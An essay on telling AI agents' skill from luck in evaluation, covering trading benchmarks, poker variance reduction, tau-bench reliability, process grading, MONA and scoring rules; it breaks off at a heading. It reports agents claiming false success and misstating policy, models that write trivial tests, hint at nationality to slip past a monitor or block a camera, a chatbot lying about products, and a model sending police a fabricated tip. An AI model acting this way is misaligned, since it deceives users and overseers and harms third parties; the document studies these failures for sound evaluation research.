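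This makes it plausible that an agent learns more from a lucky run than the one choice that happened to work. If an agent reasons that backups are a waste of time and the data survives, training reinforces that reasoning as well as the skipped backup, and the agent might apply the same reasoning to other precautions. This is still a conjecture. The lottery runs come closest to testing what models learn from luck alone, because they rewarded careless work as often as good work, but the researchers tested those models only on more puzzles of the same kind.

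## How can an agent's skill be told from its luck on real tasks?

The server example gave the odds of losing data, so anyone could work out that skipping the backup was a bad choice. On most real tasks nobody knows the odds, so a developer has to estimate an agent's skill from results that depend partly on chance. This is especially hard in stock trading, because prices move for many reasons that no trader controls, yet benchmarks commonly rank trading agents by their returns.

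### Two runs of the same trader

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) replayed three periods of the US stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the long fall of 2022, and most of 2026, when prices rose. An agent began each period with $100,000 and could trade 56 large stocks after every fifth trading day. It saw only the prices and news headlines published before each decision. The study covers 91 runs by six small and medium-sized models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

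When two runs of the same model in the same period differed only in the random seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices), they ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

Both runs faced the same prices and ended differently because the model bought different stocks, so this is not quite the luck that separates the two drivers. But if the model had no good reason to prefer one set of stocks to the other, it was luck which set went up.

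The 5.2-point gap also tells us how many runs a fair comparison needs. Suppose that the results of repeated runs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Two runs then differ on average by 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so

σ = 5.2 / 1.13 ≈ 4.6 points

Now suppose one model really is better than another by d = 2 points. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equally good. On the normal curve, these choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors. The number of runs needed for each model is

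n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d² = 2 × 7.84 × 21.2 / 4 ≈ 83

Halving the edge quadruples the number of runs needed, so detecting a 1-point edge would take about 330 runs per model. Wang had at most six runs of any model in one period with the company names hidden. With six runs each, a comparison of two models has an 80% chance of detecting an edge only if the edge is about 7 points or more.

Comparing the best and worst of several models increases the gap that luck alone can produce. If six equally good models had one run each, the highest score would beat the lowest by about 2.5σ on average, or nearly 12 points. The averages behind the 8.7-point gap came from one to six runs per model, so luck could explain much of it.

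### Market exposure and alpha

Eighty-three runs would average out the randomness in a model's own choices, but they would all trade in the same year, so they wouldn't average out the luck of that year's market. In 2022, the index fund SPY, which tracks the 500 largest US companies, lost 18.6%, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 3.7% on average. But Luna kept much of its money in cash, which would have reduced its loss whichever stocks it had picked, so the smaller loss doesn't by itself show that it traded skillfully.

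Wang separates the two with a standard method from finance, a regression of each run's daily returns on four factors:

return above cash = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + noise

The market factor is SPY's return above cash. The other factors are the extra returns of small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. Each β (beta) measures how strongly the agent's return moved with one factor, and α (alpha) is the average return that the factors don't explain. Alpha is the part that might reflect skill in picking stocks.

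GPT-5.6 Luna's market beta in 2022 was 0.29, so it tended to lose about 0.29% when the market fell by 1%. Its alpha was −3.0% a year. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return.

Holding cash in a falling market would be a skill if the agents had seen the fall coming, but their record in 2020 suggests they had not. They held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom of the crash, and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the rebound. A simple trend-following rule, which makes no forecast, gained 67.4% that year, more than any of the agents.

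Alpha is a fairer measure than the raw return but still a noisy one. A single run's alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 points after a year. To detect a true alpha of 2 points with 80% power, an agent would need

(2.8 × 7.2 / 2)² ≈ 100 years

of trading. The average over all the runs is much more informative, and it leaves little room for a positive alpha in these models. It doesn't rule out that some particular model has a small edge.

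### Comparing each trade with a random one

An agent makes many trades in a year, so judging them one by one gives more evidence than the final return. But a stock can rise after an agent buys it because its whole sector rose that day. Wang therefore replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and whether the agent bought or sold, and repeated this 1,000 times. The random versions had the same market conditions and sector news, so if an agent chooses well within a sector, its actual trades should beat most of them.

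The agents' runs did about as well as chance would predict. On average they beat 54% of their random versions, and a run with no skill would beat 50%. Seven of the 91 runs ranked in the top 5% and six in the bottom 5%, where chance would put four or five in each. The stocks that the agents sold beat the index by an average of 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell too early.

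The comparison also shows that a gain over the index can be mistaken for skill. Twenty trading days after a purchase, the stocks the agents had bought were 1.01% ahead of the index, a statistically significant gain. But the stocks they had sold were also ahead, by 0.94%. Both groups did well because the 56 stocks are those of today's largest companies, so using them in a replay of 2020 or 2022 means choosing stocks with hindsight.

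In paired runs by two of the models, agents earned about as much with no news, or with headlines about the wrong companies, as they did with the right headlines. The agents had cited news as a reason for 29% of their decisions, so a judge reading those explanations might have mistaken a lucky purchase for a well-informed one.

These were general-purpose models with only public information and no tools. An agent with private data or a tested strategy could do better, and the same method would measure how much better.

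### Profits in 2025 and losses in 2026

Earlier live benchmarks, which let agents trade in real time, reached more optimistic conclusions. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested four agent designs, each with five models, on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies for two months. It concluded that agents consistently beat buying an asset and holding it.

Their results don't support this. On Tesla, the best agent gained 40.83%, while holding the stock gained 46.88%. Only 23 of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset beat holding the asset, and 16 of those were on BioMarin, the only one of the four assets that fell. One design gained 39.66% on the cryptocurrency Ethereum and lost 29.15% on Tesla. With so many combinations tested over only two months, some large gains were likely even if no agent had any skill.

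*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days. All made money on US stocks, but 17 lost money on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. To check that the models weren't guessing, the researchers calculated what each would have earned by making the same changes several days late. The delay cost up to about 2% on Polymarket, which they took as evidence that the decisions used current information. In stocks, however, a two-day delay slightly raised the average return. All 21 models also traded over the same single 50-day period, so they don't provide 21 independent results.

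In September 2026, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues published a much larger record, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, which describes two fleets of agents that their own laboratory had built. In the first, 3,505 agents traded real money in speculative cryptocurrencies for 21 days, and 16.2% finished with a profit. In the second, several hundred agents traded cryptocurrency contracts from June to August, mostly with imaginary money at real prices.

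Neither fleet had any measurable ability to predict which way prices would move. The second fleet won 41% of its completed trades, while a sample of human traders on the same exchange won 50%. The exact gap deserves little weight, because the fleet's figure comes from only 353 trades over four days, many of which would have risen or fallen together. A better test of skill is whether the same agents keep winning. The correlation between agents' rankings in one period and the next was 0.018, very close to the zero expected from luck alone.

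Barton and colleagues also measured how much results differ by luck alone. Groups of agents with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart. In three pairs of identical set-ups that traded 15 minutes apart, one set-up made money and the other lost it. The first pair made $21 and lost $88, the second made $17 and lost $38, and the third made $9 and lost $75. An improvement smaller than these gaps could easily be noise. The laboratory had learned this from retracting three of its own earlier results.

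The losses weren't all bad luck, though. Agents in the second fleet typically borrowed to make their positions five times larger, and they did this equally in calm and volatile markets. About 3% of positions were forcibly closed because losses had used up the agent's stake, and these positions accounted for 74% of gross losses. A reviewer can criticise this way of sizing positions before any loss occurs, because it is visible in the orders.

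### Subtracting the luck of the cards

Poker researchers met the same problem years earlier. In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), which professionals consider a huge margin. Yet *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. A later test of a stronger program, Libratus, against four professionals lasted 20 days and had a $200,000 prize pool, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

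AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, gets more information from each hand by subtracting the estimated effect of luck. Before each card, it estimates the player's average position over all the cards that might come. After the card, it estimates the position again. It then corrects the final result for the difference:

corrected result = chips won + sum of (estimate before each card − estimate after it)

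The correction therefore subtracts the estimated value of a good card from the player's result and adds back the estimated loss from a bad one. These corrections average zero over all the cards that could have come, so the corrected result has the same long-run average as the real one. This holds even if the estimates of each position are poor, as long as the odds of each card are right.

The server example shows why the odds matter so much. When a run skips the backup, whether the data survives depends on chance.

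| | Data survives (98%) | Data lost (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 10 | −1,000 | −10.2 |
| Corrected, with everything estimated correctly | −10.2 | −10.2 | −10.2 |
| Corrected, with a loss wrongly valued at −500 | −0.2 | −500.2 | −10.2 |
| Corrected, with the risk wrongly put at 0.1% | 8.99 | 8.99 | 8.99 |

Undervaluing the loss leaves some luck in the score but doesn't change the average, whereas underestimating the risk removes all the luck but gives the wrong answer every time. The answer is wrong because 8.99 is higher than the 8 points for making a backup. This error doesn't arise in poker because everyone knows what is in the deck. Nobody knows the odds for next week's share prices, so Wang had to compare trades with random ones instead.

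AIVAT also corrects for some luck in the play itself. Good poker players act partly at random, such as by bluffing with a certain hand 30% of the time. If researchers know a program's strategy, they can correct for its random choices as they do for the cards, and average over the other hands it might have held. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, this cut the standard deviation of a program's results from 25.96 to 8.10 chips a hand. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many are enough. Earlier methods that corrected only for the cards reduced the standard deviation by 18%.

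Researchers now use the method on language models. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had 14 models play 5,000 hands each against the poker company GTO Wizard's own program, and all of them lost. The best, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands after correction for luck. The much older GPT-4 lost 136, about twice as much as an agent that folds whenever it can, which lost about 65.

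Even with the AIVAT correction, 5,000 hands were too few to rank the top two models. GPT-5.3 scored −16 ± 3 and GPT-5.4 scored −17.8 ± 3.7, so their ranges overlap. GPT-5.4's hands cost $1,915. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten, so the same precision without it would have taken 50,000 hands and about $19,000. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tested a language-model agent against the same program, reports a thirtyfold reduction.

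A score corrected for luck still measures play against only one opponent. GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to the other player, so a model doesn't lose more by being predictable. Provost and colleagues suspect that a cleverer opponent could exploit the models heavily. AIVAT can't correct for this limit of the test, because it corrects only for luck.

### Succeeding every time

Most office work has no deck of cards with known odds, but a developer can often repeat a task. In tau-bench, a popular test of customer service, an agent deals with a simulated customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase, for example. It usually passes if the company's database ends in the right state. The test's designers report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then

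pass^k = pᵏ

for that task, and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. This is much stricter than pass@k, which needs only one success. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^4 of 66% and a pass^8 of 43%.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models four times on every task in tau-bench's retail and airline sections. We can use pass^4 and pass@4 together to sort the retail tasks by how often each model passed them.

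| Retail tasks | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Passed all four times | 58% | 31% | 46% |
| Passed one to three times | 34% | 52% | 38% |
| Never passed | 8% | 17% | 16% |

If GPT-5 had the same 79% chance of passing every task, it would have passed about 39% of them (0.79⁴) on all four attempts. It passed 58% on all four, so much of the difference between its successes and failures comes from differences between the tasks and would show up again on another attempt. Chance matters most for the middle group. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, that group is more than half of the tasks, and a single attempt at one of them shows little about how well the model handles it.

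Four attempts are unlikely to reveal a rare disaster. An agent that always skips the backup on the server would have to do 35 clean-ups before its chance of passing them all fell below one half.

### Successes that broke the rules

Repeating a test also doesn't help if the test misses what the agent did wrong. Cao and colleagues call a run a "corrupt success" if the agent passed but broke at least one of six requirements. The agent had to have done what it claimed to have done, follow company policy, describe that policy truthfully, report data such as prices accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

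By this standard, the share of reported successes that were corrupt ranged from about 27% for GPT-5, in both sections, to 78% for Mistral-Large-3 in the airline section. When only clean successes were counted, pass^4 on the retail tasks fell from 58% to 24% for GPT-5, from 31% to 4% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and from 46% to 3% for Mistral-Large-3. This moved Mistral-Large-3 from ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking to slightly behind it.

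The verdicts came from GPT-5, which read the company's policy, information about the correct solution and the whole conversation. GPT-5 was also one of the models being judged. The researchers examined all 131 corrupt successes in the airline section by hand and agreed with about 94–95% of the verdicts for each model. This is good evidence that the violations were real, but it can't reveal violations that GPT-5 missed, and GPT-5 may have missed more in its own conversations than in those of other models.

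Other work gives reason to worry about missed faults. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs in tau-bench's successor where the agent said it had finished a task but hadn't. The paper tested whether five judge models, each with several sets of instructions, could tell these false successes from real ones. The best combination ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier based on the words in the conversation reached 83%. The judges relied too heavily on confident closing messages.

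That weakness suggests that even a judge with the full record may believe an agent because it sounds confident, much as the judges in earlier experiments let a known result influence their ratings. It doesn't carry over directly to corrupt successes, because Advani's agents had failed their tasks and Cao and colleagues' had passed.

Few of the corrupt successes look like luck. When an agent invents a rule or quotes a false price, the customer has already received bad service, and a grader that checks only the database would not detect it on any rerun. Such cases are grading errors, as are forbidden actions that leave the database looking right, because the same action would pass again. In the airline section, false statements about policy or data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 65% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 55% of Mistral-Large-3's.

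Some faults in the simulator produced lucky passes. The simulated customer, played by GPT-4.1, occasionally agreed to an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out. If the action was a mistake, the agent could pass because it never got to make it. On another attempt, the customer might have stayed for one more message, and the agent would have failed. Cao and colleagues found only a small number of such cases.

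A skipped check, like the unchecked refunds in Mohammadi's simulation, is harder to classify. The benchmark always supplies the same customer, so if that customer is eligible, every rerun will pass. Within the benchmark, this is an error in the measure. In a real shop, the next customer may not be eligible, so the agent's success depends on who happens to ask. To expose this kind of luck, a developer has to vary the customer as well as repeat the task.

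GPT-5 completed 87% of the retail tasks without any violation at least once in four attempts, but only 24% of them all four times. On the 63% it completed properly in some attempts but not all, whether a customer got proper service depended on the luck of which attempt they got. The agent's mixed results on those tasks were mostly not luck, because its own choices differed between attempts.

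## Would it be better to grade the decision than the result?

A developer could give every run that skips the backup the same low grade, whether or not the data survives. This would remove resultant luck from the score, but the grader would have to know which choices are good. A grader who misjudges a choice may misjudge it every time, so the error may not average out over many runs as bad luck does.

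### When results are enough

Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, compares praise and blame to the rewards in reinforcement learning. If we judge people to shape what they do next, we can ask if they learn better when judged by their results or by whether they chose the option with the highest expected value.

His first example favours results. Mariko's family fishes for a living and will go on killing fish whatever she does. Fish left on the deck suffocate, so she volunteers to kill them quickly by destroying the brain. She misses 1% of the time, and the fish then flops around for a minute, perhaps suffering more than if she had left it alone. Tomasik gives a clean kill a value of +1, a miss −1 and suffocation 0. The average value of Mariko's method is therefore

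0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

and she will learn to keep using it even if people praise every clean kill and blame every miss. Tomasik has in mind Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value and moves it part of the way towards each new result. If it moves a tenth of the way, one miss lowers the estimate from 0.98 to about 0.78. It would take seven misses in a row to make suffocation look better.

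This works only if the rewards match what the results are really worth and there are enough attempts to learn from. In Tomasik's second example, you can choose whether to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, one more chicken endures a life of suffering on a factory farm, and if it lands tails, two chickens are spared that life. Each toss spares half a chicken on average, so you should toss, and getting heads is no reason to stop. You already know the odds, so learning from the results would only add noise.

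Other decisions come up too rarely for anyone to learn from the average. Tomasik cites Noam Chomsky's view that the leaders who caused the Cuban Missile Crisis don't escape blame just because no nuclear war followed.

He therefore recommends judging by results for small, frequent actions where failure does little harm, and by expected value when we have good prior knowledge, when there will be only a few attempts, or when failure would be disastrous. A single company's server belongs in the second group. After 20 clean-ups without a backup, there is a 67% chance that the company has lost nothing, in which case skipping the backup will appear to be worth 10 points, against 8 for backing up.

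Tomasik also suggests a mixture, in which the learner starts from the best prior estimate and changes it slowly. Suppose the server agent starts by valuing a skipped backup at −10.2. If each result moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward that result, 22 lucky runs in a row are enough to make skipping look better than backing up, and the chance that the first 22 are all lucky is 64%. If each result moves it only a hundredth of the way, it takes 231 lucky runs in a row, and the chance that the first 231 are all lucky is below 1%.

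Judging by expected value has a weakness that Tomasik calls cheating. People can adjust their beliefs until the option they wanted anyway seems best, and observers can't always tell whether someone's intentions were good.

### Grading the steps

Process grading avoids some of this by checking the work itself. Much of the research is on mathematics, where a grader can check a solution line by line. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models on grade-school problems by process and by outcome. A model trained on final answers got 23.5% of the answers wrong, barely more than the 22.3% for one trained to imitate human-written solutions.

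The reasoning differed more. Models trained only on final answers made a wrong step in at least 12.4% of their right answers, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with step-by-step feedback. These figures are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed, but the model trained on steps did better whether the count includes only errors that both checkers found (0.5% against 2.1%) or all errors that either found (7.1% against 22.8%).

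A grader can learn something about good steps from results alone. Uesato and colleagues also trained a grader, using only final results, to predict whether each solution would reach the right answer. Its ratings agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the results themselves. Training a model against this grader reduced the share of right answers with flawed steps to 5.5%.

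In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at the AI company OpenAI worked on harder problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps and trained one grader on these labels and another on final answers. Each grader then picked the best of many solutions written by the same model. On recent science and mathematics exams, the step grader's picks were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the other grader's. The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, but a smaller experiment with identical sets gave the same ranking. The researchers did not use either grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they showed that step grading is better for choosing answers but did not test whether it produces a better reasoner.

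*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) argues that grading steps has no fundamental advantage over grading results. It proves that learning from results needs more data by a factor that grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, provided the training data covers the relevant choices well enough. It concludes that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the training methods. But a polynomial factor can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 100-step task would need 10,000 times as much data.

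Some recent training methods grade both the decision and the result. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives models logic problems in which a statement may be true, false or impossible to settle from the facts given. The model argues for each verdict and then chooses one. For "true" and "false", it also writes a formal proof, which a computer checks in the proof language Lean. The reward for the final answer applies to the whole response, but each argument also earns a separate reward that applies only to its own words, so training can reinforce a sound argument even when the final answer is wrong. Average results on three models were 1.8% to 6.4% better than those of the strongest rival methods, though part of the gain may come from letting the models repair rejected proofs during the test.

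A proof is valid or invalid whatever happens afterwards, which makes it ideal for process grading. On a server, the closest equivalent is a check that the backup finished before the deletion began. That check would catch every reckless run, but an agent that gets full marks for making a backup gains nothing by testing whether the backup works. Scoring the result would at least sometimes penalise a useless backup.

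### Rewarding an overseer's forecast

Most decisions have no proof to check, so whoever grades them has to forecast what they will lead to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on such forecasts at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Under MONA, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for an action is

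immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later

and nothing that happens afterwards changes it. An overseer who knew the 2% risk would give every skipped backup −10.2 and every completed one 8, so luck would play no part.

Farquhar and colleagues instead wanted to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. They worried that an agent might learn a plan that earns high rewards in a way no human overseer would notice or understand. If later rewards don't count, training gives the agent no reason to set up such a plan.

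They compared MONA with ordinary training in three small experiments, using the same rewards for both:

- **Writing tests.** A model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less reward and wrote better code.
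- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never objected. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.
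- **Pushing boxes.** A simple program earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score twice. With MONA, it pushed in one box and finished.

Even quite poor forecasts could be good enough. In the box game, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the forecasts and could still get good behaviour, although when the errors were large they had to let the program consider somewhat more of the future.

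But the forecasts had to stay independent of results. In another version of the loan experiment, the approval for each rewritten application depended on how good a decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The model being trained soon learned to convey the nationality through its tone again, because the fixed copy responded to that tone.

MONA's main drawback is that agents can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer grading each move would probably have taught the program not to play it. Similarly, an agent with sound but unfamiliar evidence that a clean-up was safe would learn to make a needless backup.

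MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing the expected answers into the code, and it leaves the agent with a reason to impress its overseer. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring first. They meant it for agents whose plans people can no longer follow.

### Scoring the agent's own forecasts

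Proper scoring rules, which on average reward honest probabilities, offer a middle way between grading results and grading decisions. The agent makes a forecast, which is scored against the outcome, so the overseer doesn't need to forecast anything.

The Brier score, one of the best known of these rules, is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a way to train language models with it, called RLCR. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

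reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

A model that claims certainty and happens to be right earns more than an honest one, 1 against 0.91. So luck still affects each score, but on average honesty wins. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

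p² − (q − p)²

which is highest when q equals p. Honest reporting then earns p², so the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules, when added to a reward for right answers, can favor a deliberate mistake over an honest answer. The logarithmic rule, for example, gives the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. Under the Brier score, the honest answer averages 0.25 and the deliberate mistake still earns 0.

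A plain right-or-wrong reward has the opposite fault. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it will make models overconfident. Suppose a model chooses between option A, which is right 90% of the time, and option B, which is right the other 10%. If each right choice earns 1 point, A always earns more on average, so training pushes the model's probability for A towards 100%. A reward used in one open-source project instead subtracts from that point score the probability the model gave to its choice. Once the model gives A 90% and B 10%, each option earns zero on average and training stops changing the probabilities. On average, this reward pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score.

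Bereket and Leskovec found that training on proper scores worked, at least for forecasts, once they removed the division from GRPO. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends Brier-score training to the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as at the end. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets, so developers should test how a model responds to a particular combination of rewards.

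Scoring forecasts also gives an agent little incentive to estimate rare risks accurately. An agent that puts the 2% risk of losing data at zero scores only 0.02², or 0.0004, worse on average than an honest one. But an agent that believed the risk was zero would skip the backup and lose the company about 18 points a run. A developer would have to give these forecasts much more weight, or use a rule that penalizes confident mistakes about rare events more heavily. The developer also needs to run some clean-ups without a backup, perhaps on copies of the server, to learn whether the forecasts are right.

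### Graders who like what sounds right

Human and model graders may reward an agent for sounding careful instead of choosing well. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this with explanations of why a request had been denied. If a request fails for two reasons, an explanation that mentions only one may be true but useless, because fixing that one problem won't get the request approved.

Three judge models rated thousands of such explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84–89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and rated a useful explanation above a useless one only 56–62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked whether changing the stated facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna rated the useful explanation higher 97% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. This supports asking a capable judge to forecast consequences,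 as MONA does, over asking whether the reasons are correct. However, a question about overall quality worked about as well for GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B, and much better for Qwen3.8-27B.

In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) reports that a judge model favoured bad advice. The study used the records of 800 Open University students at four points in their courses. For each student, five systems recommended either an action, such as a call from a tutor, or doing nothing. The judge model scored the recommendations and the reasoning behind them. Atkinson also compared the recommendations with his own rule, which picks the ideal action partly from how the student's course ended. No student received the advice, so these simulated results show how well each system matched the rule, not whether its advice would have helped anyone.

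| System | Average match with the rule | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with text search | 65% | 0.743 |
| GPT-4o with database queries | 56% | 0.818 |
| GPT-4o with a structured summary | 87% | 0.899 |
| Small trained model, explained by GPT-4o | 95% | 0.849 |
| Same trained model, explained by Granite | 95% | 0.918 |

The scores don't support the claim in Atkinson's discussion that the judge ranked the worst system highest. The judge scored the worst system above the second worst, but it scored both below the three that matched the rule better, and it gave its top score to one of the best. The last two rows are better evidence that wording matters, because those systems make the same decisions and differ only in which model writes the explanation.

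The study is weak evidence, partly because its figures are inconsistent. It reports that on day 56 the system with the structured summary recommended action for 73.5% of students, while the rule called for action for only 29.9%. If so, the system can't have matched the rule for more than about 56% of students, but the results table lists 89.8% agreement for that day. Atkinson also runs the company that developed the trained system.

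Other evidence is more favourable to judges. In *GAUGE* (2026), four judge models ranked agents in much the same order as direct checks of whether the agents had completed their tasks, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. Among the 11 best agents, which were nearly equal, the correlations fell to between 0.25 and 0.51. Compared with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 also favoured agents built on Claude models. So judges may be good enough to reject a poor agent but not to choose between two good ones.

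A developer can also train a model on a judge's opinion and use results to check that opinion. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) trained a model to give business advice that a judge model rated highly, then used companies' past records to estimate how the recommended actions affected profits. Because the judge had no part in these estimates, they could reveal advice that it rated highly without improving profits.

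### Letting evaluators see what happened

In one series of experiments, evaluators gave better feedback once they knew the consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper couldn't. When training rewarded the chatbot for how satisfied shoppers were at the end of the conversation, it learned to mislead them. For example, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models had this resolution when neither did.

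Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated consequence before they rate the conversation. An evaluator might learn that the customer bought the television and that it wasn't 8K. In training, a language model played both the customer and the evaluator. The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
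|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |
| Average value to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Shoppers liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. A purchase that failed to meet the shopper's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Shoppers advised by the first chatbot scored below 0 on average, which is worse than if they had bought nothing.

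This is consistent with the findings on outcome bias. Participants in Baron and Hershey's medical cases already had the relevant facts, including the 8% risk, so they learned little or nothing about the decision from the patient's death. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study lacked facts that the chatbot had. When the television turned out not to be 8K, they learned that the chatbot had told them something false that it could have checked at the time. This result therefore deserves weight under the informativeness principle.

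Ratings given in hindsight could still penalise a chatbot for bad luck in the same shop. Some product listings didn't specify a feature, and a chatbot might honestly tell the customer so. If the customer bought the product anyway and was disappointed that it lacked the feature, a low rating would penalise an honest answer.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss this method and think foresight will be safer for future systems more capable than people. They accept that hindsight can stop a chatbot from flattering or deceiving its user in a single reply. But they worry that an agent rewarded for later events will learn to manipulate those events, as the loan model did through its fixed copy. Liang and colleagues reduce this risk by simulating facts about the product independently of what the chatbot said, but the simulated customer still reads its message and acts on it.

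In the television example, a simpler remedy would be for the developer to show evaluators the product's features instead of the result of the purchase. They would then catch the false claim without learning whether the customer had been lucky.

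## Should a harmless mistake by an AI agent be treated like a harmful one?

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was running a test in which it had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, and the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

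Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with several others that "had minimal real-world impact". The police agreed that their safeguards had limited the impact. But in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), they said this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". The two statements are compatible because Anthropic was describing the outcome and the police were describing the act.

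The act looks bad given the information available to the model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a post on a website about AI failures, quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene. The page gave no description of the killer, so the model had enough information to tell that it was making this up. Some of the fault lies with Anthropic, which had sent the model to live websites. Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions".

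It is less clear how much luck was involved. If the spam filter catches nearly every false tip, sending one was never likely to do much harm. If it misses half of them, the police were lucky. We can't tell which is true from one marked tip. Either way, the filter was the police's precaution, so it doesn't make the model's choice any better.

### If officers had acted on the tip

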